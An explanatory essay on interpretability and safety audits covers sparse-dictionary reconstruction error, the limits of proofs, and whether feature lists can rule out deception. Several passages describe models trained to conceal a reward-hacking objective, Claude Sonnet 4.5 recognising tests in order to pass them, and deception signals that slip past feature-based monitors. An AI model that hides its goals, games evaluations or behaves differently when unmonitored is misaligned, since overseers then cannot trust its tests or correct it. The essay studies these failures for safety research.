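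Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points and 100 unexplained parts can each change that lead by 1 point in either direction. If the changes are independent, they typically add up to about 10 points, so the model is almost always right. In the worst case they add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless someone can show why it doesn't happen. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, an explanation could identify every meaningful part of a model without being enough to prove that the model works.

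The paper suggests settling for arguments about what typically happens. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but the conclusion would then depend on an assumption about the noise, such as independence, and could be wrong on inputs where the assumption fails. The researchers also could not find a much shorter way to check the copying part, even though they knew what it did, and the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the models.

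### Proofs about larger models

The models in that experiment were tiny, and it took a lot of human work to write the proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to get a proof from a trained dictionary instead. A crosscoder is a dictionary that uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at many layers. For each layer, the method bounds the error as

error ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error

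where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of at most 1, the bound is 3 after two layers and 1,023 after ten, even if the actual error stays small.

On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several latents act on the same neuron, because the method treats each neuron as if only one latent mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent accounted for 30% of the total input to a neuron. Adding a penalty for these interactions raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. So part of the problem comes from the tools, though even the improved crosscoders remain far from explaining a whole model.

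In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a narrower result for larger models, up to Gemma 2 2B. They prove a limit on how far a dictionary's output can be from the model's own for any activation in the region produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. For GPT-2, the limits became much looser in later layers. This at least partly reflects larger errors, because they also found activations in those layers for which the error was larger.

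Replacing one word with a synonym also changed which latents were most active. GPT-2 kept as few as 11 of its 20 strongest autoencoder latents on average, and Gemma 2 2B kept about 17. The dictionary isn't always the cause, because GPT-2's own most likely next token changed for 21% of these edits. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of the GPT-2 dictionaries with the proof in mind and made its limit about 90% tighter, but they could still prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest latents would stay among the strongest. They had to treat every layer separately because the software that checks such proofs can't yet handle a full language model.

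Nobody has yet derived a useful guarantee about a whole large language model from an explanation of its features. A complete explanation may still be possible, since a proof requires more than most people mean by an explanation. But the lack of such a guarantee shows that calling whatever the features leave unexplained "just noise" is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

### Training a model to be explainable

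If existing models are too tangled to explain, one could train more interpretable ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed.

The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss, so the difference can't just be because the sparse models were worse at predicting text. The researchers could also make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. When they removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the task dropped severely. This check is important because a search for a small circuit that can do a task might find one that the full model doesn't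 rely on.

For a model of a given size, sparser weights give simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. The circuits themselves are also somewhat disputed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues for understanding them one weight at a time, but it also cites a LessWrong post from the same year titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

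These results are good evidence that a model's explainability depends partly on its training. They are weaker evidence about whether the models already in use can be explained. To link sparse models to existing ones, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. Predictions stayed good when the computation switched between sparse and dense layers. But a sparse model trained to imitate a dense one could use a different mechanism to get the same result, just as a transcoder can.

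### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. For example, if a dictionary has no latent for a particular coffee shop, Olah would say the feature is too rare, while Smith would say the model may not have a separate feature for it. A researcher could choose a few hundred similarly rare subjects and train dictionaries on text where they are common. If latents for them appeared, and the model turned out to use the corresponding directions, that would support Olah. If the latents still didn't appear, Smith's account would look better.

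Researchers could also measure how much of a model is irreducible detail by replacing the mechanisms they understand with written rules, putting everything else in a table of corrections, and tracking how the table grows with model size. If the table grew much more slowly than the number of weights, that would be strong evidence for reusable structure. If it grew at the same rate, a short and complete explanation would be unlikely.

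Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Smith, again following Dennett, points out that you can predict what a calculator will do from the rules of arithmetic without knowing how it represents numbers internally. Some people would say this is enough to understand the calculator, but an engineer who needs to know why it gives a wrong answer for very large numbers would disagree.

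People could also disagree about an explanation made up of a billion accurate descriptions. No one could read it all, but a person with a good search tool, or an AI system, might be able to use it to answer any particular question. If complexity depends on the reader, as Gauderis and colleagues argue, the same explanation could be too long for one reader and usable for another, even though the model and what researchers know about it are the same.

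## How complete an explanation must be for safety work

Safety researchers may use features to find a problem in a model, such as a hidden goal, or to show that the model doesn't have it. They can find the problem with only some of the features that reveal it, but to rule it out they need every feature that could be part of it.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for about 60% of London boroughs. Suppose another dictionary likewise covers 60% of the features involved in some kind of misconduct, and a scheme uses five such features. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that at least one of the five has a latent is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, while the chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or 8%. The dictionary could be good enough to notice the scheme but a poor basis for ruling one out. The 99% is also optimistic, because dictionaries mostly miss rare features, and features for misconduct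 are probably rare in ordinary text.

### The enumeration argument

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues argued for a full list of a model's features because they wanted a way to be confident that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't provide that confidence because nobody can try every input. A full list would let someone make a claim about every feature at once. It might also reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to look for.

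In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. The model computes everything it does from its features.
2. This list contains every feature, with a correct account of each.
3. Nothing on the list, and no circuit built from it, produces deliberate deception.
4. Therefore the model never deliberately deceives anyone.

Elhage and colleagues call a full list of features only "a significant step" towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. Their caution is justified because a harmful plan might combine features that are harmless on their own, and checking the features one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

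They also explain why superposition makes the second step so hard. In a network without superposition, where every feature has its own neuron, a list of the neurons is a list of the features. In a network with superposition, researchers don't know how many directions to look for, so they can't tell when the list is finished. It also isn't enough to understand the model on one narrow kind of text at a time, because the claim has to hold for all text, including text unlike anything in the training data. (Going back to neurons fixes the length of the list but still leaves the accuracy of the descriptions and the third step.)

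### Why a small average error defeats the argument

If there is any reconstruction error, the list may be incomplete, and a small average error helps surprisingly little. Suppose an activation has length 100, and the model refuses a request if the activation's component along one direction is above zero. For one dangerous request, that component is 5. A dictionary leaves 20% of the activation's squared length unexplained, which is typical of the large dictionaries described earlier. The error's squared length is then 2,000, so its length is about 45.

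If the layer has 4,000 dimensions and the error points in a random direction, its component along the refusal direction is typically about 45 ÷ √4,000, or 0.7. The reconstruction then keeps most of the 5, and the spliced model still refuses. But the error's direction might not be random. If just 1.25% of the error's squared length lies along the refusal direction, the error accounts for the whole 5, and the latents contain none of it. The size of the error alone can rule this out only if the error is shorter than 5, which means leaving less than 0.25% of the activation's squared length unexplained. This dictionary leaves 80 times that much.

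A signal for deceiving the user could be missing from the latents in the same way. At a strength of 5, it would make up 0.25% of the activation's squared length, and the error is large enough to contain 80 perpendicular signals of that strength. Someone who reads only the latents can't tell whether the error contains a deception signal.

Rare failures barely affect an average, as in the splicing tests, but an attacker can search for them. If something in the error makes the model comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in a billion, anyone who finds that prompt can use it every time. A model might also behave differently only in a rare situation, such as when it appears that nobody is monitoring it.

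### Audits of models with a planted problem

Researchers can test whether features help to find problems by hiding a problem in a model and asking other people to look for it. Anthropic did this in 2025 by training a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them had access to its weights and a sample of its training data.

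Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists extracting a hidden goal as one of the successes of sparse autoencoders. But Sam Marks, who worked on the audit, has since pointed out that semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, was also a good way to investigate the model. The audit is therefore good evidence that features can lead auditors to a hidden goal, but weaker evidence that auditors need them. Features might matter more to outside auditors who can't see the training data.

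Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and for hiding that it did so. The model also exploited five biases that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it seems to have learned the general objective and not just the specific behaviors.

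Another AI system questioned the model in 100 separate attempts to make it confess, but the confession rate was close to zero, even when the questioner had been given the secret. Two less direct methods also failed, though they had produced relevant information from Anthropic's original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

The researchers then used a public dictionary trained on the original Llama. They ranked latents by their total activity at the start of the model's replies and looked at the top 20. In conversations, one of these latents was active just where the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or added a country's population in brackets. The same latent was also active on the invented documents. This result is impressive because the dictionary was not trained on the modified model.

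Before the extra training, however, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on a description written for the original Llama could easily have skipped it. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped someone who didn't.

A small follow-up, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, found latents whose activity differed between replies that hid the objective and replies that admitted it. The difference survived a correction for testing many latents at once. But it disappeared when the measurement covered the whole conversation rather than only the model's replies, so averaging over too much text can hide a real signal.

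### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Partial understanding has also helped audit a commercial model. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in a model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the difference between just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

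The researchers showed that the 0% was misleading even though they understood very little of the model. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. Even a result of 0% after steering would not have ruled out misalignment. Steering can also have side effects, so researchers have to check that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

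### Detecting a problem that has a name

Researchers often know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. They can then train a linear probe on those examples, without needing a list of features. Sparse autoencoders might still have an advantage if a classifier built on a few readable latents worked better than the probe in unfamiliar cases.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using activations from layer 20. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which is text added to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones, then on 3,850 from other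 datasets with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen.

The team scored each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Single latents did much worse. About 20 latents together worked almost perfectly on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

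The researchers also trained probes on the full reconstruction, which uses every active latent. These probes scored lower than the plain probe by the following amounts:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope with further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction seems to contain nearly everything the probe needs. If the reported differences are in AUROC, the first dictionary lowers the score on unfamiliar prompts from about 0.999 to 0.951, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. So a test on familiar text can make the missing information look unimportant even when it matters for new attacks.

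Smith and colleagues can't say why this happened. The model may not represent harmful intent as one simple concept, or the dictionary may have missed or distorted it. Marks objects that the experiments with a few latents don't test whether a dictionary is complete, because even a perfect dictionary might not make such classifiers work better in new situations. This objection to those experiments is fair, but it is weaker against the probes trained on the full reconstruction.

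In other comparisons, too, dictionaries added little when the concept was known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng and colleagues report that classifiers built on latents had no overall advantage, even when data was scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, though they did better on some individual tasks. Adding latents to a combination of other methods should have helped if they held useful information those methods lacked, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no consistent gain.

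Peng and colleagues also describe Wu and colleagues' study of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the autoencoder at making a model's answers include a chosen concept.

Latents were more useful for noticing things nobody had asked about. Smith and colleagues found a latent for question marks that separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. A plain probe would have learned this difference too, but the latent let the researchers spot it and clean the data, which presumably improved the plain probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws, such as running a probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages on which it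 responds most strongly.

The evidence therefore supports using features mainly to find problems that nobody has identified yet. But what features miss is hardest to measure for these problems, because there are no labelled examples to count.

### Ambitious and pragmatic research programmes

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for, partly because they want to use it for different things. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. One of his main reasons, according to *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a set of notes on his essay, is that misalignment is much harder to detect when nobody knows why a model does what it does. Developers could therefore end up with a model that seeks power or deceives people without any visible sign.

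Detecting most problems is a more modest goal than ruling them out, and it doesn't require a complete list of features. But it is hard to know when anyone has reached that goal, because calculating the share of problems detected would require a list of all of them, which nobody has.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He thinks people have given up on it too early, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that are faithful to the model, including the work on weight-sparse transformers. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. This could matter in cases like Sonnet 4.5, where a score of 0% might have meant that the model was well aligned or that it recognised the tests. It was hard to tell which from its answers alone.

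Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue nearly complete explanations, but now takes what it calls a pragmatic approach. The researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and pick a measurable task that stands in for it, which they call a proxy task. They then try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change:

- The reconstruction error of dictionaries shows no sign of going away.
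- Models repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is much more computation to explain.
- Researchers can now study worrying behaviour directly, because current models show it.

The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, and now thinks this was a mistake. It could not say how low the error needed to be, or what a given error implied about a dictionary's usefulness. It thinks researchers should judge even ambitious work by what it lets them do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also argues for measuring progress on tasks that are useful in the real world.

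Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to find deception reliably on its own. In a July 2025 interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give the robust guarantees some people want. He also said interpretability had already produced results useful for safety and could achieve more with a pragmatic approach. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises this approach as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

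How much protection this gives depends on whether the misses are random. If a monitor had an independent 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of noticing a concept each time the model used it, it would miss it three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But if the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the monitor misses it every time. If 10% of concepts have no latent, watching for longer can raise the share of concepts detected to at most 90%. The other techniques therefore need to be able to detect concepts that the dictionary lacks.

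*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach requires interpretability researchers to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compares their methods with ones that skip that work. The research that continues is whatever scored well, which may not be what produced the most understanding. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that only catches a model explicitly deciding to lie. Such a detector could do well on a proxy task but fail on strategic deception. But the team points out that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by requiring a researcher to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

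Marks doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate explanations would be worth much more than vague ones. He thinks if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. He assigns only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He expects more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, they may want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes. A reply to Marks questions how often such cases would arise if developers tried hard to create the data.

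*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* includes the older sceptical view that current work leaves too much of models' performance unexplained, which suggests that it is far from useful. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a good counterexample when the goal is to find problems, but the objection still stands when the goal is to rule them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The pragmatists are probably right about what helps most with today's models, but success on their tasks would not supply the missing steps of the enumeration argument.

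### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is still evidence, and planted problems offer a way to estimate how strong it is. Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 planted problems and never raise a false alarm, so their miss rate is about 10%. If a new model had a 20% chance of such a problem before the audit, a clean result lowers it to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

This is a large improvement, but 2.4% may still be too high for a catastrophic problem. The figure also holds only if real problems are about as easy to find as planted ones. Real problems might be subtler than those researchers deliberately train into a model, or involve features that the dictionary lacks. Auditors should therefore plant many kinds of problems and report the miss rate for each.

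### What to disclose

A report claiming that features explain a model should give readers enough information to work out which use the explanation can support. It should state:

1. What exactly the features explain, in which version of the model, and whether the claim is that a problem exists or that it doesn't. Shi and colleagues use six levels of claims about a feature, ranging from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and a report should say which level its evidence reaches.
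2. Which inputs the researchers used, including any jailbreaks, long tasks with tools or altered internal states. If a behaviour never occurred in a million randomly chosen prompts, its rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about three in a million (at 95% confidence).
3. How the researchers made the dictionary, including its layers, width, live latents, L0 and training text, and whether they trained it on this version of the model.
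4. How much is missing. This includes the FVU with its exact definition, the effect of splicing on predictions at the median and in the worst cases, and the result of replacing all the layers at once. For a circuit, it also includes the share of influence that comes from error nodes and whether the explanation takes attention patterns as given.
5. Whether the missing part matters for the behaviour in question. Researchers can compare a probe trained on the full activations with one trained on the reconstructions, using unfamiliar inputs. They can also check whether restoring the error changes the behaviour.
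6. How many latents have tested descriptions, and how the scores change when each latent counts in proportion to how often it is active. Smith and colleagues point out that a dictionary could have thousands of clear latents for particular word pairs and a few unreadable ones that do all the reconstruction. Its plain average would be excellent.
7. How the method compares with simpler ones, such as a linear probe, a prompt or a search of the training data, and with random controls.
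8. How the researchers searched, including how many latents and prompts they examined, whether they knew the answer beforehand, and how often the method failed. If they claim that a problem is absent, they should also give their miss rate on planted problems and explain why a real one would be no harder to find.
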